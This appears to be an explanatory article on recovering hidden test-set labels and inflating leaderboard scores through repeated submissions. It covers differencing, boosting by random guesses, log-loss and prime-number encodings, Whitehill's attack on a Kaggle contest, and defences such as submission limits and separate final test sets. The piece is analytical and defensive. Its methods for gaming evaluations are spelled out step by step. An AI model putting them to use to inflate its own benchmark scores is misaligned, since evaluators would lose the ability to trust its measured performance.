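# Reconstructing hidden test sets from repeated aggregate scores

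## Hidden test sets, published scores and what they can reveal

A hidden test set is a collection of examples whose correct answers an organiser keeps secret to measure how well a machine-learning model handles material it has not learned from. Competition hosts use hidden test sets to rank entrants, benchmark maintainers use them to compare models, and auditors can use them to check a product. The person whose model is tested usually receives a single number, an aggregate score. Because that score depends on the secret answers, it carries some information about them, and someone who can request many scores can combine that information. In the worst case, they recover the full list of answers. They may also raise their model's score without improving the model.

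### Training data, test data and two leaderboards

Most of the theory concerns classification, where a model sorts each input into one of a fixed number of classes, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. The correct class is the input's label. A developer fits the model to labelled training data and then needs separate test data, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

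*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual competition format. The organiser publishes the training set in full and the test inputs without their labels. A submission is a list of predicted labels, one for each test input. Entrants submit as often as the rules allow, and a leaderboard ranks the teams by their best score.

Kaggle, a competition platform, divides the test set in two. Scores on the public part appear on a live leaderboard during the contest, while scores on the private part stay secret until the end and decide the final ranking. (On Zindi, another platform, the public part is about 30% of the test data, according to the rule quoted in Brainiac's forum post *How Public and Private test set was split* (2025).) Entrants usually receive all the test inputs together and aren't told which part each belongs to, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. According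 to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the split exists to stop entrants from using repeated submissions to reconstruct the labels that decide the final ranking. It doesn't protect the public leaderboard, where, as Blum and Hardt note, Kaggle's users often report scores that turn out too high once the final ranking appears. To protect the public leaderboard, Kaggle mainly limits how often a team may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of its score it sees.

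The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, adopted the two-part design late. They used the same 100 hidden tasks for interim scores in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and by their own estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) they had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks. A single score reveals very little, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) points out that many teams making thousands of attempts can work out characteristics of the hidden tasks by noticing which modifications change the score. This argument identifies a risk but does not measure how far scores had drifted. The organisers still acted on it, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set of 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for the final result.

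### Accuracy, log loss and adaptive submission

Accuracy is the fraction of test items a submission gets right, so 742 correct answers out of 1,000 give 0.742. Log loss is used when the model gives probabilities instead of single answers. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.22 for that item, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

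An adaptive submission is one chosen based on earlier scores. For example, a developer might try a new setting, see the leaderboard score go up and keep the setting for the next attempt. Blum and Hardt write this as f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}), where some rule A produces the t-th submission from all the previous submissions f and their scores R. The definition does not require bad intent. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that in ordinary practice, once a team changes its model because of a test score, the model depends on the test data and the usual statistical guarantee no longer holds.

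Suppose a developer commits to k submissions before seeing any score. Under the standard bound, which Blum and Hardt give, the chance that any of the k measured accuracies differs from the true accuracy (the accuracy on an unlimited supply of fresh cases) by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. With n = 1,000 and a 5% chance of failure, ε is about 4.3 percentage points for one submission and only 6.4 for a hundred, so reusing the test set adds little error when submissions don't depend on earlier scores. If they may depend on earlier scores, the bound does not apply, and the worst-case error grows like √(k/n) rather than √(log k/n), as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) recount in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*.

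### Two submissions that differ in one answer

In the simplest case, an entrant can learn a hidden label by changing one answer and comparing the scores. Suppose a submission scores 0.742 on 1,000 items with binary labels, 0 or 1, and the entrant resubmits it with only the answer to item 17 changed from 0 to 1. If the score rises to 0.743, the label of item 17 is 1. If it falls to 0.741, the label is 0. The entrant doesn't need a model or even need to look at the item.

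With more than two classes, changing one answer may also leave the score unchanged, which means that both answers were wrong and rules out two classes for that item. With binary labels, an unchanged score on a public leaderboard means that the changed item belongs to the private part of the test. If the organiser scores every item, the original submission and 999 single changes are enough to work out all 1,000 binary labels, since the last one follows from the original number of correct answers. Rounding scores to two decimal places protects the labels a little, because on a test of this size it hides a change of one item unless the score is next to a rounding boundary.

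Privacy researchers call this a differencing argument. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork gives the example of a medical database that refuses questions about individuals. Someone can ask how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers shows whether Mr X has the trait. Dwork adds that encrypting the database would not help, because the leak occurs when the database works as intended. The same applies to a confidential audit in which the model owner never sees the test data, because anyone who receives exact scores can compute the differences between them.

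Differential privacy is a guarantee designed to defeat this kind of subtraction. A randomised procedure K satisfies it, in Dwork's definition, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) in S].

With ε = 0.1, an output that has a 10% chance when one record is absent can have at most about an 11% chance when it is present. A common looser version of differential privacy also allows a small probability of failure. An exact accuracy score fails the strict definition for every ε. Changing one label can move the score from 0.742 to 0.743 with certainty, so the probability of reporting 0.743 rises from 0 to 1, and no finite factor allows that increase. To meet the definition, the organiser has to add randomness to the score. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature and notes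 that large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use it.

### What leaks, and in which setting

Score inflation is a rise in the measured score that does not carry over to fresh data. Label recovery means working out the hidden correct answers to individual items. Someone who has recovered all the labels can submit them and score 100%, but a developer can inflate a score without being sure of any label. A developer might also learn which inputs are in the test set, and could then train on them or have people answer them by hand.

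Label recovery and input membership have close counterparts in the privacy literature. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues distinguish reconstruction, where an attacker finds the secret bit of nearly everyone in a dataset, from tracing, where the attacker learns whether a particular person is in the dataset. In their genetic example of tracing, researchers with a person's DNA and a study's published averages could tell whether that person had taken part, and the US National Institutes of Health changed its access rules as a result. Tracing is a more modest goal than reconstruction and is sometimes possible where reconstruction is provably impossible. Score inflation has no close counterpart because privacy researchers study what an attacker learns about the records, not how well the attacker's predictions score on them.

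Some of what a developer learns from a score is legitimate. If a drop in accuracy shows that a model handles blurred photographs badly, and the developer fixes this, the model will also improve on blurred photographs outside the test set. Dwork and colleagues make the same distinction for medical data. Learning that smoking causes cancer is the purpose of a study, even though it reveals something about every smoker who took part.

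A developer's options also depend on which parts of the test set are visible. In most competitions the inputs are public and only the labels are hidden. *Exposed!* describes reconstruction attacks in this setting, where the attacker knows everything about a person except one bit. In other cases the inputs are hidden too. Some Kaggle contests now hold back the real test inputs, the private ARC-AGI tasks are secret, and in a confidential audit the owner hands over a model without seeing what the auditor will run it on. The developer then submits a program instead of a list of predictions and cannot edit the prediction for a single test item.

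Keeping the test inputs secret prevents some attacks but not others. Feldman and colleagues analyse one attack that recovers the labels of part of the test set exactly, and it needs the inputs. Their other attack only inflates the score, and it works without the attacker seeing the inputs because the submitted model can apply a fixed scrambling rule to its answer for each input separately. A developer who suspects that a certain photograph is in the hidden set can also still use subtraction to check, by submitting two variants of a model that give different answers only on that photograph. With binary labels and exact accuracy, the two scores differ if the photograph is in the set and match if it is not. This use of subtraction is an inference from the arithmetic, not one of the published attacks.

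### The counting limit

Changing one answer at a time uses more submissions than necessary to recover labels. Five binary labels, for example, can be recovered from four accuracy scores. The first submission is all 1s, and its score gives the total number of labels that are 1. The other three submissions are all 1s except for a pair of 0s, on items 4 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. Each of these scores, combined with the total, gives the number of 1s among that pair's labels. If any pair has zero or two 1s, item 5 is known, so the pair counts give items 2, 3 and 4, and the total gives item 1. If every pair has exactly one 1, items 2, 3 and 4 all have the opposite label to item 5. The total is then 3 or 4 if item 5 is 0, and 1 or 2 if item 5 is 1, so it determines all five labels.

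How far can such schemes go? The accuracy on n items can take only n+1 values, from none correct to all correct. A sequence of k scores can therefore come out in at most (n+1)^k ways, a count that Feldman and colleagues use in their proofs. It holds for adaptive submissions as well, because the scores so far determine what a given strategy submits next. Now, n binary labels can be arranged in 2^n ways. If two arrangements lead to the same sequence of scores, nothing in the scores can tell them apart, so full recovery requires (n+1)^k ≥ 2^n, or

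k ≥ n / log₂(n+1).

Each score on an n-item test carries at most log₂(n+1) bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. For 1,000 items this is just under 10 bits, so **recovering 1,000 arbitrary labels takes at least 101 exact scores**. If the organiser reports only pass or fail, each result carries at most one bit, so the minimum is 1,000 results.

No strategy can use fewer scores than that floor, and a real one may need more. Galvin's *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) explains why, using a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. Each weighing gives the number of counterfeits in a chosen pile, much as an accuracy score gives the number of 1s in a chosen set of items once the total is known. For a random arrangement, this number nearly always falls within a few multiples of √n of its average, so it carries about half of log₂ n bits,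 and a list of weighings fixed in advance must be about twice as long as the floor. Kjos-Hanssen's *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) gives an explicit lower bound that works out to about 180 scores for 1,000 labels. Kjos-Hanssen also restates a construction from the 1960s that handles 1,024 items in 255 weighings, or 256 accuracy scores including the one needed to obtain the total.

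This limit applies to arbitrary labels, but a developer who already has a good model starts with most of the answers. If the model is known to get exactly 900 of the 1,000 right, the developer only needs to find which 100 are wrong. That takes about 464 bits, so the minimum falls to 47 further scores. The limit also applies only to accuracy. Log loss can take far more than n+1 values, and *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) reports recovering every label in simulated sets of up to ten items from a single score.

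Inflating a score takes much less information than recovering the labels. Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 random binary answers and learns only whether the accuracy is at least one half. If it is, the entrant keeps the answers; if not, the entrant reverses them all. The number of correct answers in a random list differs from 500 by about 12.6 on average, so the final list averages roughly 51.3% on the hidden set and 50% on fresh data. One bit of information therefore raises the expected score by more than a percentage point, while full recovery would take a thousand bits. The entrant still cannot identify the label of any particular item with much confidence.

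Feldman and colleagues showed that, for binary labels, k exact scores allow inflation of at most order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Their bound extends to any form of feedback, based on the number of bits it reveals. Because of the square root, doubling the inflation takes four times as many submissions, so the early scores are the most valuable. An entrant can reach the √(k/n) rate with a boosting attack, which takes a majority vote of random submissions that happened to score above chance.

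## Climbing an accuracy leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe the boosting attack for a test with binary labels and an accuracy score. (Boosting is the machine-learning term for combining many weak predictors into a stronger one.) The entrant needs no model and never looks at the test inputs. The attack has four steps:

1. Write k lists of random answers, tossing a fair coin for every item.
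2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that score at least one half and discard the others.
4. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

Only the last submission depends on any score, so the entrant can write all k random lists on the first day and submit them in any order.

### Why the vote beats chance

Suppose the organiser scores n items. A list of random guesses gets each one right with probability 1/2, so its accuracy averages 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). About half of such lists score above 1/2, and by the normal approximation, they exceed it by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4/√n. By symmetry, a list kept for scoring above 1/2 is right on any given scored item with probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

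With n = 4,000, that advantage is 0.63 percentage points, so a kept list averages 2,025 right answers instead of 2,000. This is useless on its own, but the vote adds up the advantages of many lists. If the entrant keeps m lists, the number of right votes on an item averages m/2 + 0.4m/√n, with a standard deviation of √m/2. The lead over an even split grows in proportion to m and the random variation only in proportion to √m, so the lead is 0.8√(m/n) standard deviations. Since m is about k/2, this equals 0.56√(k/n). The majority is right with probability Φ(0.56√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small k/n, this is close to 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain of order √(k/n) with probability 2/3.

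With k = 1,000 submissions, the entrant keeps about 500 lists. On a typical scored item, about 253 of the 500 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 11. That is 0.28 standard deviations above half, so the majority is right 61% of the time and the final submission gets about 2,440 of the 4,000 scored items right.

On all other items it is still guessing. Their labels had no influence on which lists the entrant kept, so the votes on them remain fair coin tosses. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score of the final submission improved steadily with k, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. The entrant did not need to know which labels counted. (Blum and Hardt's own leaderboard rule, the Ladder, let through only a small bias under the same attack.)

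This form of the attack discards the low-scoring lists, which are half of its submissions. Reversing them instead raises the expected accuracy in the example from 61% to about 65.5%. Feldman and colleagues weight each vote by the score of its list, which improves on the original attack in their two-class simulations. Under the normal approximation, the weighted version has an expected accuracy of Φ(√(k/n)), or 69% in the example.

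Voting isn't necessary either. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, divide the items into about k groups and give every item in a group the same answer. An entrant can submit all 0s, then switch one group at a time to 1s and see which answer scores higher for that group. With 4,000 random labels and 1,000 submissions, each group has four items, and the more common label covers 2.75 of them on average, which again gives 69% accuracy.

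### Rounding the score

Kaggle's limit on the number of digits barely affects the boosting attack. The entrant only needs to know whether each score is above or below one half, and random scores vary by on the order of 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000. Rounding much more finely than that can only change the result for lists that score very close to one half, and those contribute least to the vote. Blum and Hardt's theorem holds as long as every reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one. Kaggle's scores at the time were accurate to 0.00001, which meets this condition for test sets of up to 10 billion items.

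Much coarser rounding would work. If the organiser of the 4,000-item test rounded scores to the nearest five percentage points, only about one random list in 600 would score anything other than 50%. But such a leaderboard could not separate honest entries two points apart. Rounding defeats the group method more easily, because switching four answers moves the score by at most 0.1 points, which rounding to whole percentage points would usually hide.

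### Mixing two candidate solutions

An attack that starts at 50% accuracy is of little use on a leaderboard where ordinary models score 80%. Hardt generalised it by noticing that every random binary list is a mixture of the all-0s list and the all-1s list. Any two submissions can replace those lists, so the labels no longer have to be binary. The entrant makes each mixture by tossing a coin for every item to decide which submission supplies the answer. The entrant keeps the mixtures that score above the average of the two originals' scores, then follows whichever original most of them chose for each item. The result approaches the best possible combination of the two originals, so the attack gains nothing on items where they agree.

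Hardt tried this on a simulation of the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle competition to predict how long patients would spend in hospital, which ran from April 2011 to April 2013 with a prize pool of $3 million. In the simulation, the public score improved from 0.4623 to 0.4519 (lower is better) within about 700 submissions. That improvement would have moved an entrant from rank 146 to rank 6 on the real leaderboard. One team in the actual competition made 671 submissions, so the number was plausible. Reaching first place took many more submissions, and Hardt's code for it runs the attack five times with 500 mixtures each.

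Hardt had no access to the real labels, so the ranks depend on modelling assumptions. The code, published as *The Leaderboard Problem*, draws artificial labels for the scored 30% of 70,943 test cases. Most simulated patients never go to hospital, and the rest have stays drawn from a simple distribution, which Hardt fitted to two benchmark scores published by Kaggle. The code appears to mistake the score of the all-zeros prediction, 0.522, for a mean square. Under the competition's formula it is a root mean square, so the mean square is 0.273. As a result, about 9% of the simulated patients go to hospital instead of 18%, and their stays are too long.

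A more important assumption is that the two starting solutions had unrelated errors. Hardt made each solution by adding separate random noise to the simulated truth, so a good mixture could remove many of the errors. Real entries are more alike. In another Kaggle competition, Blum and Hardt found that the best submissions failed on roughly the same items. The simulation shows that the attack can work from a respectable starting score, but rank 6 is probably an optimistic estimate because mixing two similar entries would improve the score less.

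Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, replaced the artificial labels with archived results of real language models on four benchmarks. Each submission was a router that used a random rule to send each prompt to one of two models. They split each benchmark's examples into three parts, which they used to choose a pair of models with complementary errors, run the attack and check the outcome. On HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks, the pair was Grok 4 and o3, and the attack used 32,768 submissions on 1,064 examples. In 56% of 250 trials, the final router came first on the reused examples but not on the fresh ones, even though the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. The figure was 93% when the attacker instead saw the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks.

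On all four benchmarks, no final router ranked first on the fresh examples in any trial. Competitions allow far fewer than 32,768 submissions, but with records alone, 2,048 submissions produced false winners in 76% of trials on LiveBench, where the attack had only 204 examples to fit. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary model development.

The attack gains accuracy more slowly when there are many classes. Acharya and Suresh show that with m classes and n test items, the best achievable gain from a small number of submissions k is of order √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. An entrant with a good model can avoid much of this penalty by considering only the model's top few guesses for each item. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from the predictions of a standard model with about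 75% accuracy. Restricting the attack to the model's two most likely classes for each image makes the problem nearly binary. Their best attack raised the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions, which is enough to change a ranking but far less than the attack would gain on a binary test.

### Recovering every label from accuracy scores

The boosting attack leaves the entrant unsure of every individual label. Changing one answer at a time determines them all with certainty, but takes about n submissions, or 4,000 in the running example. The counting limit for 4,000 labels is only 335 submissions. Mathematicians have studied this gap since 1960 as the coin-weighing problem, the spring-scale puzzle that Galvin discusses. *Signature Codes for a Noisy Adder Multiple Access Channel* (2022) notes that the board game Mastermind with two colours is the same problem to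 within one query. Each answer in that game is an accuracy score, since it gives the number of positions the guesser got right.

Random submissions are again surprisingly effective. Two possible label lists that differ in many places give a random submission the same score with a probability of order 1/√n, because the difference between the two scores is spread over roughly √n values. The chance that they agree on all of k random submissions is therefore about n^(−k/2). There are 2^n possible label lists, so the true one should be the only survivor once n^(k/2) exceeds 2^n, which happens at

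k ≈ 2n / log₂ n.

Erdős and Rényi proved this in 1963, according to *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020). For n = 4,000, the formula gives about 670 submissions.

The guarantee covers one hidden list with high probability. A single fixed set of weighings that works for every possible list is harder to obtain. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) gives Erdős and Rényi's bound for such a set as about 3.17n/log₂ n weighings. Lindström, and independently Cantor and Mills, soon reduced their bound to 2n/log₂ n with explicit designs. Bshouty points out in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* that a computer can decode the results of these designs quickly, whereas the obvious way to decode random weighings is to search all 2^n lists.

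The Cantor–Mills design repeats a simple trick. Suppose the entrant can learn a + b + c and a − b for three labels a, b and c. The two results add up to 2a + c, which is odd if c is 1 and even if c is 0. Subtracting c leaves 2a, which gives a, and then b follows. The same trick turns any design that finds s labels in r weighings into one that finds 2s + r labels in 2r weighings. Two weighings find 3 labels, four find 8, eight find 20 and 1,024 find 6,144. A weighing that subtracts labels takes two ordinary weighings, but Cantor and Mills showed by a more careful analysis that about 2n/log₂ n ordinary weighings are enough to find n labels.

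When Martinsson and Su wrote, it was still an open question whether a strategy that chooses each weighing after seeing earlier results could avoid the factor of 2.

These formulas hold in the limit, and actual designs for a few thousand labels need somewhat more weighings. For 1,024 items, the formula gives 205 weighings, while the design that Kjos-Hanssen restates uses 255. Four copies of that design cover the 4,000-item test, so 1,021 accuracy scores, including one for a starting submission, recover every label. The plain boosting attack reaches 61% accuracy with nearly as many scores. With a single copy of the design, the entrant knows 1,024 labels after 256 scores and can expect about 63% accuracy by guessing the rest.

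An entrant with a good model can treat the model's wrong answers as the counterfeit coins. The entrant can count the errors in a chosen set of items by reversing the model's answers on that set and seeing how much the score changes. Bshouty's adaptive algorithm finds d errors among n items in about 2d·log₂(n/d)/log₂ d of these weighings, plus smaller terms. For a model that gets 3,600 of 4,000 items right, the main term is about 310.

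However, exact recovery needs exact scores, and a single miscount can spoil the decoding. If a leaderboard scores only an unknown third of the items, the design must also allow for items that don't count. The boosting attack works despite both problems. It also resembles normal practice, since many honest developers combine the variants that scored well.

### Submission limits and a separate final test

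A submission limit holds back the boosting attack less than one might expect, because the early scores are the most valuable. On 4,000 scored binary labels, the normal approximation gives these expected accuracies for an entrant who knows nothing about the task:

| Submissions | Keep the lists above 50% and vote | Weight votes by score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 69% |
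| 4,000 | 71% | 84% |

Five submissions a day for three months come to 450, enough to score about 63% with weighted votes. To keep the gain below five points, the organiser would have to cap submissions at about 63 in total. Quadrupling the number of scored labels would only halve the gain, the same effect as allowing a quarter as many submissions.

Limits also apply per team. Since the random lists don't depend on earlier scores, ten accounts could submit 100 lists each and pool the results at the end. Competition rules usually forbid multiple accounts, but the organiser has to detect them. A limit is more effective against full recovery, which needs at least 335 exact scores.

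A separate final test set removes the inflation from the final ranking, as the 8,000 unscored labels in Blum and Hardt's experiment illustrate. Hardt's simulated climb to rank 6 would have won no prize money for the same reason. During the competition, though, other teams may abandon good ideas because a meaningless score ranks above theirs on the public leaderboard. The final set also protects only the first ranking that uses it. If the organiser reuses it in the next competition, its published scores become feedback, as happened with the 100 hidden ARC-AGI tasks.

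Recovered public labels can still help an entrant when the competition has a final test set. If the test inputs are visible, an entrant who has worked out 4,000 labels has 4,000 extra training examples. A model trained on them could also do better on the final set, and nobody could tell from the final score whether the entrant had achieved that improvement within the rules.

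## Recovering every label from loss and ranking scores

Every correct answer adds the same amount to an accuracy score, so an entrant learns how many answers were right but not which ones. Log loss can reveal the individual labels, because the entrant chooses a probability for each class of each item, and these probabilities determine how much each possible label adds to the total. The entrant can choose them so that every possible list of labels gives a different score, then look up which list matches the returned score.

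Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes. For the first item, the entrant submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and whatever remains, which are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.497. For the second item, they are e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, or 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2, 1 and 0.70 for the first item and 8, 4 and 0.02 for the second. The score averages the two that belong to the correct classes:

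| | Second item is class 1 | Second item is class 2 | Second item is class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine values differ, even after rounding to one decimal place. If the score is 3, the first item belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. An accuracy score on two items can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it cannot distinguish between nine possibilities.

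### The attack on a cervical cancer competition

Whitehill used this idea in a real Kaggle competition in May and June 2017. Intel and the medical-device company MobileODT wanted a program to predict the most effective treatment from a cervical scan. In the first stage, entrants received 1,821 labelled training images and 512 test images in three classes. They could submit five times a day, and Kaggle returned the log loss on all 512 test images without adding noise.

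Whitehill worked through the images in small batches. Each submission had three parts:

- For images whose labels Whitehill already knew, it gave the correct class a probability of almost 1, which adds almost nothing to the loss.
- For images left for later, it gave each class a probability of 1/3, which adds ln 3, or 1.10, whichever class is correct.
- For the batch under test, it gave specially chosen probabilities.

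Whitehill multiplied the score by 512, subtracted the first two contributions, which are known in advance, and compared the remainder with the total that each possible labelling of the batch would give. A batch of four images has 81 possible labellings and a batch of six has 729, so a computer can check them all quickly.

The difficult step was choosing the probabilities for the batch. Random ones would work if scores had unlimited digits, but with limited digits two labellings can give losses too close to tell apart. In one of Whitehill's examples with four images, two labellings give losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488, although no two of the submitted probabilities are within 0.025 of each other. Whitehill therefore generated about 10,000 random sets of probabilities, with some probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁴, and kept the set with the largest gap between its two closest losses. The best gap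 was 0.019 for four images and 0.0015 for six. For seven images, Whitehill never found a gap above 0.0001.

Rounding explains why batches of six images worked but batches of seven did not. Kaggle showed five decimals, so a score could be off by 0.000005. Converting the score on 512 images into the average loss of a batch of six multiplies that error by 512/6, to about 0.0004. The correct labelling is still the closest match if the error is below half the gap, which is about 0.0008 for six images but at most 0.00005 for seven.

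The first two submissions tested one label each to check the code, the next 30 tested four each, and the rest tested six each. After 98 submissions, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a loss of 0.00000, without downloading the images or training a model. This put the entry in 4th place out of 848, with the same loss as several others. At five submissions a day, 98 submissions take 20 days.

Each submission gave Whitehill only slightly more information than an accuracy score could in theory. A batch of six three-class labels contains 9.5 bits, while an accuracy score on 512 items provides at most 9 bits. At 9 bits per score, recovering 512 such labels would take at least 91 accuracy scores. But coin-weighing designs need about twice the theoretical minimum number of scores, even for binary labels, whereas the log-loss attack needs only subtraction and a short search.

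In the second stage, the organisers used a larger test set, and the original 512 images made up a quarter of it. The live leaderboard still covered only those 512, so Whitehill's entry kept its perfect score until the final results on June 21. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 prize, used the whole test set. Whitehill had submitted 1/3 for every class on the new images and fell to 225th.

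That entry's final loss comes to 0.82, and it still ranked above 623 others. On the new images alone, its loss would have been 1.10, so the leaked quarter improved even the final result. Whitehill concludes that organisers should rank entrants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score, a condition this competition's final test set did not meet.

### How many labels fit into one batch

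Whitehill also proved a limit on batch size. If an entrant gave the correct class a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite, so competition hosts replace very small probabilities with a minimum γ, such as 10⁻¹⁵. A single image can then add at most −ln γ to the total, which is 34.5 for that minimum. The average loss of a batch must lie between about 0 and 34.5, and all its possible labellings have to share that interval. With c classes and m images there are c^m labellings, so the smallest gap between them is at most

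[ln(1 − (c−1)γ) − ln γ] / (c^m − 1).

For ten images in three classes, the largest possible gap between labellings is about 0.0006. A score with five decimals on 512 images can separate labellings of such a batch if they are at least 0.0005 apart, so ten images are just possible. Each additional image cuts the gap to a third, which rules out eleven. Whitehill's random search stopped at six images, and even a perfect search could only have reduced the 98 rounds to about 52.

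By the same calculation, an organiser who raises the minimum probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.01 only lowers the largest batch from ten images to eight. Removing digits from the score has a larger effect. With the original minimum, a batch can contain at most seven images at four decimals, five at three decimals and two at two decimals.

### When only an unknown part of the test set counts

Whitehill designed a second attack for leaderboards that score only a secret part of the test set, and simulated it on a three-class test set of 2,048 items, where only 512 items counted toward the score.

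The entrant first submits 1/3 for every class of every item except one. If the score is exactly ln 3, that item isn't scored, and the entrant tries another. Once an item changes the score, the size of the change depends on the item's label and the number of scored items, so the entrant checks every combination of the two for the best match. The entrant then tests four items at a time. Each can have any of three labels or be unscored, which gives 256 possibilities per batch. Since all other items stay at 1/3, the entrant's leaderboard position doesn't improve until the end, when the entrant submits all the recovered labels.

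The results depended heavily on the number of decimals in the score. Whitehill ran 100 simulations for each setting:

| Decimals in the score | Inferred labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

Guessing gives 33.3%. The entrant often miscounted the scored items, but this made little difference to the accuracy of the labels.

Rounding to one decimal almost defeats this attack, but an entrant could adapt by asking a simpler question. Suppose 512 three-class items count and the minimum probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The entrant submits 1/3 everywhere except on one scored item, where class 1 gets 10⁻¹⁵ and the other two classes get about a half each. If the item belongs to class 1, the loss is 1.16 and the organiser reports 1.2. If it does not, the loss is 1.10 and the organiser reports 1.1. Two submissions are enough for any label, so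 1,024 recover them all once the entrant knows which items count. At five a day that would take almost seven months. Coarse rounding therefore protects the labels mainly when the organiser also limits submissions. (This variation follows from the arithmetic and is not one of Whitehill's experiments.)

### Encoding all the labels with prime numbers

Whitehill had to find suitable probabilities by trial and error. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search with a formula. With it, a single submission recovers every label in a test set of any size, provided the score has unlimited digits.

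*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, by the same group, gives the simplest version. For binary labels, the entrant assigns a different prime p to each item and submits p/(1+p) as the probability that its label is 1. With five items, the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 give the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12.

Suppose the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The probabilities on the correct labels are then 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12. The log loss L is the average of their negative logarithms, which is 0.747, so their product is e^(−5L). The denominators multiply to 6,912 whatever the labels are. Each numerator is the item's prime if its label is 1, and 1 if its label is 0. The entrant therefore calculates

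6,912 × e^(−5L) = 165 = 3 × 5 × 11.

A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the second, third and fifth labels are 1 and the others are 0. For more than two classes, the entrant makes the probabilities proportional to 1, p, p² and so on. The exponent of p in the final product gives the item's class.

The 2020 paper used two slightly different encodings. One relies on twin primes, pairs of primes two apart, such as 5 and 7. It works for every size of test set only if there are infinitely many such pairs. The other avoids primes and gives the items odds of 2¹, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, doubling the exponent each time. The score then gives the sum of the exponents for the items labelled 1. With four items, a sum of 13, which is 1 + 4 + 8, means the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1.

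The hidden labels can be something other than test answers. Aggarwal and colleagues were concerned about a privacy-auditing tool that scores guesses about which records a model was trained on. Each record's label is "in the training data" or "not in the training data". If the tool reports log loss, the same formula recovers all of these labels without querying the model.

### The digits this takes

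Under any encoding, a score that identifies one of 2^N lists of labels needs about 0.3N digits, because it must take a different value for each list. For 1,000 labels that is about 300 digits. Kaggle showed five decimals, and the double-precision numbers that most software uses have about 16 digits.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* demonstrates this limit in experiments. With double-precision numbers, the attack recovered every list correctly only up to ten labels, and its accuracy fell to zero beyond 47. On a real set of 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, the attack got 49% of the labels right from one score, no better than random guessing.

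The solution is again to work in batches. The entrant uses primes for a few items and a probability of 1/2 for the rest, which then add a fixed amount to the loss. With five labels per score, the researchers recovered all 25,000 review labels from 5,000 scores in 53 milliseconds of computing time. Accuracy would need fewer scores, about 3,400 by the coin-weighing formula 2n/log₂ n. The researchers did not try to minimise the number of scores, and their tests with ten labels per score suggest that it could be roughly halved.

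The paper's theorem about limited precision gives a far stronger result than this. With φ-bit arithmetic, the number of scores needed is roughly Nφ/2^(φ/4), which would mean about 1,000 labels per score at 64 bits. But a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so it cannot identify more than 64 binary labels. The proof shows that a computer can tell the submitted probabilities apart, but not that it can tell the resulting scores apart. The theorem can therefore hold only if the organiser returns scores with far more digits than the entrant's numbers.

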